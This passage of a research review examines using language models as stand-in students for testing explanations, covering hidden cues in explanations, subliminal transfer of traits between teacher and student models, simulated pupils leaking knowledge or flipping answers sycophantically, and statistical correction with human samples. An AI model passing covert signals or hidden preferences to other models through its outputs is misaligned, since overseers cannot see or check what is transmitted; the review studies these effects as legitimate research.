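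*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* proposes adding a second explainer that selects words to support the wrong label. Both explainers can select a comma equally easily, so punctuation no longer shows the reader which label is right. The first explainer then does better by selecting words that are hard to find in a text with the opposite label. But those words may still mean something only to a model. On Treviso and Martins' sentence pairs, for example, the model reader did best with the jointly trained explainer's words, while people did worst with them.

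Hase and colleagues separate explanations that give away the answer from those that do not, and weight the two groups equally in their score. Pruthi and colleagues point out that this score is undefined if every explanation gives the answer away. If all but one do, the score can still be high, because the one remaining explanation gets half the weight.

Another approach is to cut the text off before the answer appears. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models progressively longer openings of solutions by 12 reasoning models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. In most tests, the ranking of the 12 models barely changed when only openings without the answer were used (an average correlation of 0.84). This suggests that the small models were not just copying answers, but they may still have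 used subtler cues, since the check excluded only openings that contained the answer itself.

**Paraphrasing.** If another model paraphrases a written explanation, codes based on punctuation or word position should disappear. A statement of the answer will survive, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep it. The paraphrasing model can also add a signal of its own. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A copy of the model trained on these paraphrases named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases by a neutral copy. The increase was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. Because the paraphrasing model itself had the trait, the experiment doesn't show whether an unrelated model would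 remove the signal from another model's text.

Paraphrasing may be more useful as a diagnostic. If a student's gain falls sharply when the wording changes but the information stays the same, the student was probably learning from the wording. Ding and colleagues' results are an example, assuming their participants were right that the information had not changed.

**Choosing a student from a different model family** is the most direct protection against subliminal learning, and it usually works well. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, which is from another family, on answers from the Qwen teacher that could count letters. Nemotron's letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% after training on ordinary Qwen answers, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of animal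 preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

But small effects can remain. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model led a Llama student to name cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%. Tang, Anand and Paulo compared many small models with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

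| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A student from another family was much less protected when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built on a different model had more influence than one built on the student's own. A student from another family should therefore learn only from the text of the explanations.

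Using a student from a different model family does not guard against codes that any model can learn, or text that suits models in general. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, two small models from different families ranked the 12 reasoning models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), and a third model largely agreed. They ranked R1's long and repetitive reasoning third of the 12, whereas Bhambri and colleagues' human participants rated R1's reasoning the least clear of four kinds of text. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and the alternatives differed. But a ranking that several model families agree on may still reflect what is useful to language models rather than to people.

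## How do models and people differ in knowledge, memory and attention?

A language model simulating a user usually knows more than the person it replaces, keeps the whole explanation in memory, and reads all of it. The extra knowledge can make the measured gain from the explanation too small or too large, depending on how the test starts. Better memory and closer attention mostly make it too large. Researchers have measured the differences in knowledge in some detail, mainly by asking models to play school pupils, but they have rarely measured how differences in knowledge, memory or attention change the gain.

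### How knowledge changes the room for improvement

Suppose that a recipient knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the others, with a probability $g$ of being right. An explanation lets the recipient work out a share $u$ of the answers they did not know. Then

$$\text{accuracy gain} = (1-k)\,(1-g)\,u$$

The first two factors make up the headroom, and $u$ measures how well the recipient uses explanations. Some invented figures for yes-or-no questions, where $g$ is 0.5, show how the two interact:

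| Recipient | Already knows ($k$) | Uses ($u$) | Accuracy without → with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20% | 40% | 60% → 76% | 16 points |
| Strong model | 90% | 90% | 95% → 99.5% | 4.5 points |
| Weak model | 20% | 90% | 60% → 96% | 36 points |

The strong model gains least, although it uses explanations far better than the person. The weak model starts at the same level as the person and gains more than twice as much as the person. Dividing each gain by the headroom gives exactly $u$, so the normalised gain removes the effect of prior knowledge but not the difference in how well people and models use what they read. The two judges in Hong and Roth's study fit this pattern, with the weaker judge gaining about twice as much as the stronger. However, both gains partly reflect refusals to guess.

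In people, $u$ depends on prior knowledge. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, use data from an earlier experiment in which readers who knew more about a subject recalled 45% of the ideas in a text, compared with 34% for readers who knew less. People who know more have less to learn but take in explanations more easily, so those with moderate knowledge may gain most. For example, suppose beginners know none of the answers and use 20% of explanations, a middle group knows a third of the answers and uses 40%, and experts know 80% and use 70%. Their gains are then 10, 13 and 7 points. A researcher therefore has to decide which of these groups the model student is meant to represent.

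Knowledge can also change which explanation looks best. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models questions from four exams, each with a recorded difficulty for human candidates. On the US medical licensing exam, 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. On the other three exams, which covered English reading and the two parts of the American SAT, the share was 22% to 32%. The order of difficulty for models correlated only weakly with the order for people, from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in SAT maths.

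An explanation that helps people with the hardest medical questions could therefore produce almost no gain in a model, while one that addresses the model's few remaining errors would look useful. Normalising the gain would not correct this, because it adjusts for how many questions the model gets wrong, not which ones. This is an inference from the difficulty data, since nobody has compared rankings of explanations on these exams.

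A small network trained from scratch, by contrast, starts without common knowledge. It can link "dentistry" to dentists only after training on data that contain the connection, so it may gain less than a person would from an explanation that relies on such knowledge.

### Telling a model to know less

Telling a model to play a beginner does not remove what it knows. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "competence paradox". Developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct its own mistakes, and researchers then ask it to be partly ignorant. Unlike a child who has never learned to add fractions, the model has the method in its parameters whatever the prompt says, and the method can still shape its answer.

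Yuan and colleagues argue that a valid simulated student must meet three conditions. It should apply its assigned misconception to every problem where the misconception matters. Its mistakes should follow from what it supposedly does not know and stay consistent across similar problems. On everything else, it should perform at its assigned level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. They offer arguments rather than experiments, but other groups have measured how far models fall short.

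Li and colleagues told their 21 models to answer the exam questions as a student who was weak in the subject. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On the medical exam, 12 of the 21 models did slightly better as weak students than with no role. As a weak student, GPT-5 still answered 91% to 98% of questions correctly, depending on the exam, so even a perfect explanation could have raised its score by only about 2 to 9 points. The prompts gave little detail about what a weak student would get wrong, and more specific prompts might work better.

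A comparison with real pupils gives a similar picture. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used records of online maths tutoring, with 382 conversations for the test. At each turn, a model received the conversation so far and wrote the pupil's next message. The researchers compared this message with what the pupil had actually written. If the pupil had made a mistake, they checked whether the model made the same one:

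| Simulated pupil | Right or wrong when the pupil was | Same mistake as the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act as a pupil | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, also given a summary of the whole conversation | 68% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real pupils' messages | 57% | 7% |

The first column makes the prompted GPT-4.1 look better than it was. The model and the pupils both gave mostly correct answers, so they often matched even though the model could not predict when a pupil would go wrong. The second column also needs caution, because nobody can predict a pupil's next mistake perfectly and the highest achievable score is unknown. But GPT-4.1 reproduced only about one in five of the pupil's mistakes even when the summary revealed them in advance. Experienced maths tutors who checked a sample of 190 turns found similar rates, 4% without the summary and 24% with it.

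### When any correction seems to work

Some tests start from a fixed wrong answer instead of the model's own, so the model's excess knowledge inflates the gain. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) gave seven language models a maths problem with a wrong answer and told each to play the pupil who had given it. For example, a pupil may work out 82 − 25 as 63 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

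The model then received one of three messages from a teacher. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, which in this example means explaining how to borrow from the tens. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception about the same kind of problem. Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of answers that changed to the correct one after each message, the *selective flip score* is

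$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A pupil who changed their answer only after relevant feedback would score 1, and one who reacted to every message in the same way would score 0. On arithmetic problems, three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
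| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

A researcher who compared GPT-OSS's final answers with the original wrong ones would credit the targeted explanation with a gain of 96 points. Explaining the wrong misconception would get 94, and just saying that the answer was wrong would get 93, only 3 points less than the targeted explanation. The test thus overstates the gain from each explanation and understates the difference between a good explanation and a bad one.

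Do and colleagues found that the models that most often corrected themselves after generic feedback were also the least sensitive to what the feedback said. They conclude that the models simply solved the problem again. Having a model first explain its wrong answer did not help. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent account of the misconception but abandoned it as soon as the teacher replied.

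The experiment had no human pupils, so it does not show how far the models differ from them. A real pupil may well correct a careless slip on hearing that the answer is wrong, whereas the ideal score of 1 assumes that every mistake comes from a lasting misconception. One teacher quoted in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025) did report a difference, saying that human students do not immediately give up a solution they have found.

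Simulated pupils can also start to show knowledge they are supposed to lack during a conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils. Each simulated pupil had a written profile that listed what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. In a subtraction task, 67% of the departures from the profile involved pupils showing knowledge that the profile ruled out. The share was 55% in a science task and 37% in an addition task. The researchers selected only conversations with at least one departure, so these figures do not show how common the problem is.

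Xu and colleagues then recreated moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge, and counted how often it broke the profile again:

| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher's last question | 62% | 22% |
| The original conversation, replayed | 88% | 37% |
| A new version of the conversation, with the model's own replies | 70% | 33% |

This suggests that a simulated user that passes a test of single questions may still fail in a longer conversation. But part of the difference probably comes from how the cases were chosen. Each one had gone wrong in its original conversation, so restoring that conversation was likely to reproduce the failure.

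Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, review research on language models as tutors. They list five faults of simulated pupils, including leaked knowledge and fake confusion, and argue that each makes the tutor look better than it is. That is true when a study measures how easily the pupil reaches the right answer. But if the study measures how much the pupil improves on what it could do unaided, a pupil that knows too much can make the tutor look less useful than it is.

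### Which remedies bring models closer to pupils?

A weaker model has more room to improve but does not reproduce a pupil's knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong models beat the average pupil in every school grade, while weaker models sometimes matched the average by coincidence. Telling a model which grade to imitate changed its accuracy, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in both subjects at every grade. A weaker model may not be much better at reacting to explanations either. In Do and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B corrected itself less often than the larger models, but targeted feedback still worked only 5 points better than misaligned feedback.

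Stating the limits of a pupil's knowledge in detail may help more. Yuan and colleagues want researchers to declare what a simulated pupil knows on a scale of five levels:

- **E0:** the researcher does not specify what the pupil knows.
- **E1:** the pupil has a fixed list of knowledge or errors.
- **E2:** the list changes as the pupil moves through a curriculum.
- **E3:** an explicit set of misconceptions or incomplete methods determines the pupil's mistakes.
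- **E4:** the researcher fits both the pupil's knowledge and the way it changes to data from real learners.

The profiles in Xu and colleagues' study stated such limits, and more capable models generally kept to them better. In Do and colleagues' study, the more capable models did worse, probably because the study gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had no stated limit to follow. With the earlier conversation available, GPT-5.5 broke the profile somewhat more often at high reasoning effort than with reasoning turned off.

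Researchers can also ask a model what pupils would find difficult, without asking it to act as a pupil. Li and colleagues showed models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it was. GPT-4.1's estimates had the highest average rank correlation with the difficulty for people, at 0.44, while GPT-5's had 0.34. Averaging each model's estimates over several student roles raised these figures to 0.51 and 0.47. Such estimates could help researchers choose questions that leave people room to improve, but they do not predict how much an explanation will help.

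Training changes a model's behaviour more than prompting does. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write examples of pupils who changed their answers only after relevant feedback, then trained two small models on these examples. Qwen3 4B's selective flip score rose by 0.56 on arithmetic problems and 0.25 on multiple-choice questions from a learning platform. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 0.45 and 0.09. But the examples contained no real pupil's reaction to feedback, so the models learned the researchers' idea of how pupils respond.

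### Training on the records of real learners

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated learners on real records. They trained Qwen3 4B on pooled answers from many learners, because most individuals leave too few records to train a model. They then trained a separate version for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths pupils.

The researchers measured two things, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Fidelity* is how closely the simulated learner reproduces the person's own behaviour: the moves a player makes, the kinds of error in a learner's essays, or the options a pupil chooses. *Responsiveness* is how often it replaces a wrong answer with the right one after reading a tutor's advice. They compared StudentSim with GPT-5.4, which received a description of each learner in its prompt:

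| | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Maths | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Fidelity improved by a large amount in chess, where each version was trained on 1,000 records of one player. Maia2, an existing program that predicts human moves from a player's rating, scored 0.45, so most of the advantage over GPT-5.4 comes from training on human games and a smaller part from training on the individual. In maths, each version had about 150 records and beat GPT-5.4 by less than 3 points on about 1,000 test answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

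The responsiveness scores are weak evidence that StudentSim resembles people, because they do not compare the simulated learner's reaction to advice with the real learner's. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the advice afterwards, so nobody knows how the players and pupils would have responded to it. A simulator that followed all advice correctly would score a perfect 1, although real learners often misunderstand explanations. Every example of advice in training also led to the right answer. StudentSim therefore learns from real data what people answer, but not how their answers change, which meets only half of the requirement for the top level of Yuan and colleagues' scale. In a test of explanations, it might start at about the right accuracy and then improve more than real learners would.

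Yang and colleagues also used StudentSim as the reward for training a chess tutor. They used the version trained on all players together, and rewarded advice that led it to a better move. Eight competitive players then rated this tutor's explanations and those of two others, without knowing which was which:

| Tutor | Explanations without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
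| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| Trained with StudentSim as the pupil | 90.5% | 3.31 |

StudentSim's realism may not be the reason for its lead. Its reward also penalised misdescriptions of the board and favoured an assigned teaching style. The GPT-5.4 reward did neither, so the penalty could account for much of the difference in errors. The players only judged the explanations, and nobody tested whether people played better after reading them.

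### What a longer explanation costs people

A language model can draw on every word of an explanation while it answers, whereas a person has to remember the relevant parts or go back and find them. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes an experiment that varied the number of lines in an explanation, the number of terms in a line, how often terms recurred, and the number of new concepts people had to learn to follow it. More complex explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied but had little effect on their accuracy, which tended to fall slightly as explanations got longer.

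A later version of the work, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found that new concepts added about 20 seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, and extra length added about 10. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both subject areas tested, but the effect of extra lines was significant in only one. People also took longer when an explanation defined a new concept separately than when it built the concept into a line, perhaps because the separate definition made the explanation harder to scan.

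Accuracy gains don't measure how long people take to use an explanation. Suppose two explanations both raise accuracy by 8 points, but one takes people 20 seconds longer per post to use. A moderator with 180 posts to check would spend an extra hour with the slower explanation. Results from a model student that reads both without difficulty would give no reason to prefer the faster one.

If people cannot take extra time to read an explanation, they may make more mistakes instead. A model student's gain will then overstate people's gain, especially for long explanations. Treviso and Martins' film-review task comes closest to measuring this bias. The model's lead over people tended to grow with the number of highlighted words, but the highlights came from different methods, so length may not be the only cause.

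Trained students remember differently, because each training example changes their parameters. With thousands of examples, a student can pick up patterns too faint for a person to notice, so its gain would overstate a person's. With only a few examples, its gain may instead be too small, because a newly created network, unlike a person, starts without understanding the words.

A model student's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it would get the same score a month later. People forget, so a trained model student's score probably overstates how much of an explanation's benefit lasts in people. No study has measured by how much, and there is little human evidence to compare with. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors that Adak and colleagues examined, ten measured how much people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

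### Pupils who always pay attention

An explanation has no effect on people who ignore it, so its average gain is the gain among readers multiplied by the share of people who read it. Suppose a long explanation adds 12 points for people who read it and a short one adds 7. If 40% of people read the long one and 90% read the short one, the average gains are 4.8 and 6.3 points. A test on simulated users that read everything would wrongly rank the long explanation first and put its average gain at 12 points instead of 4.8.

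Evidence that simulated users are too attentive comes mainly from teachers. Martynova and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored sixth-grade pupils played by GPT-3.5, a much older model. Ten found the simulated pupils rather attentive. Eight said some of their real pupils go quiet or give up when they cannot solve a problem, which the simulated pupils did not do. They also rarely showed frustration, fear or embarrassment, and seldom asked questions.

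GPT-3.5 produced 68% of the words in these conversations, whereas learners produced 12% to 34% in several sets of conversations between people. That comparison is rough, because the human conversations came from maths classrooms and language lessons. In the tutoring records used by Scarlatos and colleagues, which allow a fairer comparison, real pupils wrote 4.1 words per message on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 when it had an example conversation to imitate, and the most extensively trained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.3.

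Newer models have drawn similar complaints. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) reports on 15 trainee teachers who practised on Josh, a simulated fifth-grader asked to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. The trainees said he was sometimes "being too smart" or "talking too much", which made it harder for them to draw out his thinking.

Simulated pupils can also be too hard to teach. The 90 teachers who created the GPT-3.5 conversations rated 21% of them as untypical of a sixth-grader. These conversations averaged 16 turns, compared with 12 for the typical ones, and the pupil overcame the confusion in 43% of them, compared with 83% of the typical ones. Some teachers complained that a pupil kept repeating the same wrong solution. A good explanation could appear to have no effect if it were tested on such a pupil.

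None of these studies recorded how much of an explanation people read. They show that simulated pupils behave more attentively than many real ones, but not how much this extra attention adds to an accuracy gain.

### A simulated reader with human limits

Bai and colleagues built a different kind of stand-in, one that simulates how people read. Their simulated reader makes decisions at three levels. For each word, it chooses which letters to look at until it can identify the word with enough confidence. Within a sentence, it decides whether to move on, skip a word or go back. Across the whole text, it decides whether to continue, reread an earlier sentence or stop. It sees only part of the text clearly at any moment, and its memory keeps only the ideas that seem most important or fit best with the others. Bai and colleagues trained each level by reinforcement learning, with a reward for understanding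 the text and a penalty for time and eye movements.

They compared the simulation with 39 people who read English texts under three time limits while a device tracked their eyes. The results for people at the shortest and longest limits were:

| | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Words read per minute | 192 | 166 |
| Share of words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Rate of looking back | 0.32 | 0.59 |
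| Multiple-choice questions correct | 59% | 83% |
| Score for free recall | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Under time pressure, the simulated reader also read faster, skipped more, looked back less and understood less. At the speeds in the table, a person gets through about 96 words in 30 seconds and 250 in 90. In the 45 seconds that Kirchner and colleagues allowed for judging a maths solution, a person could get through roughly 125 to 145 words of ordinary prose.

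Bai and colleagues also tested a version with unlimited memory. This change was enough for it to answer far more questions correctly than people did and recall more of the text, even though it read faster and looked back less. The result supports the argument that a model student that retains everything will gain too much from an explanation, although the experiment measured how well readers understood a text, not how much an explanation helped them with a task.

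A researcher could use such a simulation to estimate which parts of an explanation a hurried person would see and remember, but not what the person would conclude from them. The researcher could give a language model only the remembered parts and ask it for a conclusion, but the model would still draw on its own knowledge. The researcher also has to specify how much the simulated readers know. Bai and colleagues represented this with one adjustable threshold, and their simulated readers recalled 47% of the ideas in a text with high prior knowledge and 31% with low, close to the human figures of 45% and 34%.

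A human-response model has to learn people's mistakes from thousands of recorded decisions. The simulated reader's mistakes come from limits on sight, memory and time, so it might predict how people would read a new kind of explanation before anyone collects data on it. Nobody has yet tested the simulated reader on explanations of AI systems.

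## How much can a small human sample correct a model student?

A few hundred human answers can correct a model student's average error if they cover the explanations, questions and kind of people that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The correction makes the model's answers safe to use, but in published applications to human behaviour it has reduced the number of people needed by no more than about an eighth.

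### Resemblance or correction

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of justifying the use of simulated participants. The informal way is to show that a model resembles people in one study, then use it without human participants in related studies. The evidence of resemblance may be that the model reproduces known effects or predicts individual answers, that judges cannot tell its replies from human ones, or that an expert finds its results plausible.

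A model's answers can replace people's without adjustment only if two conditions hold. First, the test materials must not have been in the model's training data, or its success on them will overstate its success on new ones. Second, in a test of explanations, the model's answers must differ from people's in the same way with the explanation as without it. Checking the second condition requires human data on the same comparison, and a researcher with enough of that data would have little need for the model.

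In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) show that models can closely match people's behaviour and still estimate treatment effects poorly. They used two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in Ghana, and trained four open language models on a pilot consisting of a fifth of each trial. In more than 80% of cases, the models' vaccination rates for the trial groups were within sampling error of the real ones, but their estimates of the treatments' effects were not detectably better than assuming no effect. A payment in Sweden raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held back for testing. Models trained only on the pilot copied its sampling error and put the effect at 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's own estimate of 1.6.

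Statistical correction uses human answers to estimate and correct for the model's bias, so it doesn't need to assume that the model resembles people. It assumes that the human sample is a random draw from the cases and people of interest, that nobody trained the model on that sample, and that the sample is large enough to estimate the bias. If these assumptions hold, the method can support a claim about people's average gain, with a valid margin of error.

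### The correction formula

The usual method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose that two people answer each of $n$ questions, one with the explanation and one without. Let $D_i$ be +1 if only the person with the explanation is right, −1 if only the other person is right, and 0 otherwise. Let $G_i$ be the same score for the model student, which also answers a much larger set of $N$ questions. Then

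$$\text{corrected gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i - G_i)$$

The first term is the model's gain on the large set. The second is the average difference between people and the model on the questions both answered.

In an invented example, explanations raise the model's accuracy by 20 points on 10,000 questions. On a random 400 questions from the same source, they raise the model's accuracy by 22 points and people's by 7, so people gain 15 points less. The corrected estimate of people's gain is 20 − 15 = 5 points. This is lower than the 7 points measured directly because explanations seem to have been slightly more helpful than usual on those 400 questions, where the model gained 22 points instead of 20.

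If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_G^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{D-G}^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 68 points for people and 63 for the model, with a correlation of 0.5. The difference $D-G$ then has a standard deviation of about 66 points, and the standard error is 3.3 points. Almost all of this error comes from the 400 human comparisons, so more model answers would barely reduce it.

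A refined version gives the model a weight $\lambda$:

$$\bar D_n + \lambda\,(\bar G_N - \bar G_n)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the formula above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the model. The best weight here is about 0.52:

| Estimate | Gain | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.0 | 0.6 | 18.8 to 21.2 |
| People alone | 7.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 to 13.7 |
| Corrected, $\lambda = 1$ | 5.0 | 3.3 | −1.6 to 11.6 |
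| Corrected, best weight | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 to 11.8 |

The model alone gives the narrowest interval but the wrong answer. The other three estimates all rule out a gain of 20 points, but none is precise enough to show whether people gain a lot or almost nothing.

### How many people does it save?

With unlimited model answers and the best weight, the human sample shrinks by the squared correlation between human and model scores, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*:

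$$\frac{n_{\text{with model}}}{n_{\text{people alone}}} \approx 1 - \rho^2$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of people needed by a quarter, 0.7 by about half, and 0.3 by only 9%. For an accuracy gain measured this way, $\rho$ is the correlation between $D$ and $G$. A model that predicts which questions people find hard may not predict which explanations will help them, so the correlation between gains may not be high.

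In Hase, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of T5 with three human readers, $\rho$ was 0.29, which would reduce the human sample needed by about 8%. Without a weight, the correction would have required about 78% more human cases than ignoring T5, because T5's own variation would have added more noise than it removed.

Savings in other fields are similar. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed experiments that combine human participants with model predictions. Adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas made the sample at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues also cite a test on two large surveys, where the improvement was up to 14%.

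In the Swedish vaccination trial, adding model predictions helped as much as adding up to 15% more participants. But a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination came within 3 percentage points of the best model's improvement in every group. In Ghana, no model produced a detectable improvement. Batistoni and colleagues also found that replacing each predicted probability with a single yes or no drawn from it removed most of the benefit. For models trained on the Swedish pilot, the average improvement fell from 10% to 2%. Researchers who test explanations should therefore record the probability a model gives to the right answer, where they can, instead of one sampled reply.

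Better study design can reduce error more than a model does. The human sample in Ghana came from 45 of 182 villages. Spreading the same number of people across all 182 would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%. Similarly, in an explanation study, 400 answers about 400 questions usually reveal more about an explanation method than 400 answers about 20 questions.

Very small human samples create another problem, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same few people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when this adds more error than the model students remove. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or 0.19 with 30 human observations, for the model students to help. Using the same observations to choose the weight and to estimate the gain also makes confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids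 this, but raises the threshold to 0.28.

### Dividing the budget

A small pilot can show whether a mixed-subjects design is worthwhile. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that uses a pilot to estimate how well the model predicts people's responses, then divides the budget between human responses and predictions. In the paper's example, a human response costs 5 dollars and a prediction one cent. For 5,000 dollars, the software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, whose responses the model predicts both with and without the treatment. This would be as precise as a study of about 1,900 people, but the example uses invented data in which predictions correlate at about 0.6 to 0.8 with the outcomes. With the correlation of 0.29 from the T5 comparison, the same design would add only as much precision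 as about 50 extra people.

Bang and colleagues take a weighted average of people's answers and the model's prediction, counting the prediction as a fixed number of extra respondents. In their surveys, 20 real respondents combined with a set of models were as accurate as 43 respondents. The improvement was much smaller for larger samples, with 100 respondents becoming as accurate as 123. The method reduces average error over many questions, but it doesn't remove the model's bias on any one of them. To use it for explanations, a researcher would need enough past human studies to know how far the model's predicted accuracy gains usually are from people's actual gains.

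### Where the correction stops applying

The −15 point correction in the example applies only to one explanation method. If the model gains 18 points from a second method, subtracting 15 would suggest a human gain of 3, but people might gain 10 points from it or lose 5. Each method needs its own human comparison. A researcher with 200 explanation methods could test a random 40 on people and estimate the average human gain across all 200, but this would not show which method is best.

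*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) goes further, proposing that a model can supply large numbers of estimates of average responses once it has passed calibration and equivalence tests against human data, with the acceptable margin fixed in advance. The proposal excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation. Passing these tests is good evidence about the comparisons they included, but an explanation outside those comparisons may benefit from a model error that the tests didn't reveal.

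A correction based on students may also fail for doctors. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, distinguish two reasons a simulated effect may be wrong. The simulated participants may differ from the target population, or the model may respond to the treatment differently from a person with the same characteristics. Human answers from one population show the combined error only for that population. Researchers who know how the human sample differs from the target population can reweight it, but reweighting can't account for a group missing from the sample.

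Retraining the explainer also makes an old correction unreliable. The human-response model built by Shu and colleagues needed no correction for an explainer trained on language-model decisions, but it needed a correction of 7.5 points for an explainer trained on the human-response model's own scores. Researchers could find that error only by collecting new human answers.

### Using models to find misread questions

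Simulated participants can also help before a study begins. The usual proposal is to simulate many designs, then run the most promising ones with people. Hullman and colleagues warn that small biases in the simulations can produce many false leads when the real effects are small. In one set of social simulations they cite, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were smaller.

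Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, use simulated participants to find ambiguous questions in a draft study, which doesn't require their answers to match real people's. Fifty simulated participants work through the draft, and a second language model reads their reasoning for signs that they understood a question in different ways. One draft question asked how often respondents had encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated participants gave a low answer or "not sure" because they doubted they could recognise it, while others answered "often" because they thought they could. The question mixed up exposure to such content with the ability to recognise it.

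On a survey with 112 questions, the system found 49 worthwhile criticisms that a language model without simulated participants missed, and missed 11 that the other model found. Four of the researchers scored the criticisms out of 3. The system's averaged 2.44, compared with 2.31 for the other model's and 1.53 for comments from paid human participants. The other model was an older version of Claude than the one the system used for its criticisms, so the simulated participants may not explain the whole advantage.

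Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. In a survey of Ethiopian women, it flagged that respondents who had said they owned no phone were later asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher had already found similar problems in the field. Another researcher said the simulated Indians resembled a stereotype from the 1980s, but still found the system's criticisms useful.

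Studies of explanations have similar problems. Before the pilot, simulated participants might have shown that people could misread the importance scores in the furniture task, but not how many would.

### A procedure for checking a model student

The following procedure starts with a set of candidate explanation methods and ends with a measured human gain:

1. **Include a no-explanation control.** Draw the test questions at random from the intended use, and have the model answer them with each explanation and with none. Add an empty explanation, as Poché and colleagues recommend.

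2. **Check the headroom.** Collect a small set of unaided human answers and compare them with the model's. If the model is right much more often, use a weaker model or questions that it cannot answer from prior knowledge. Check too that it finds roughly the same questions difficult as people do.

3. **Use several model families.** At least one should be unrelated to the model that wrote the explanations. Disagreement between families is a reason to keep an explanation in the test. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models share many errors. Discard only explanations that do far worse than the rest with every family.

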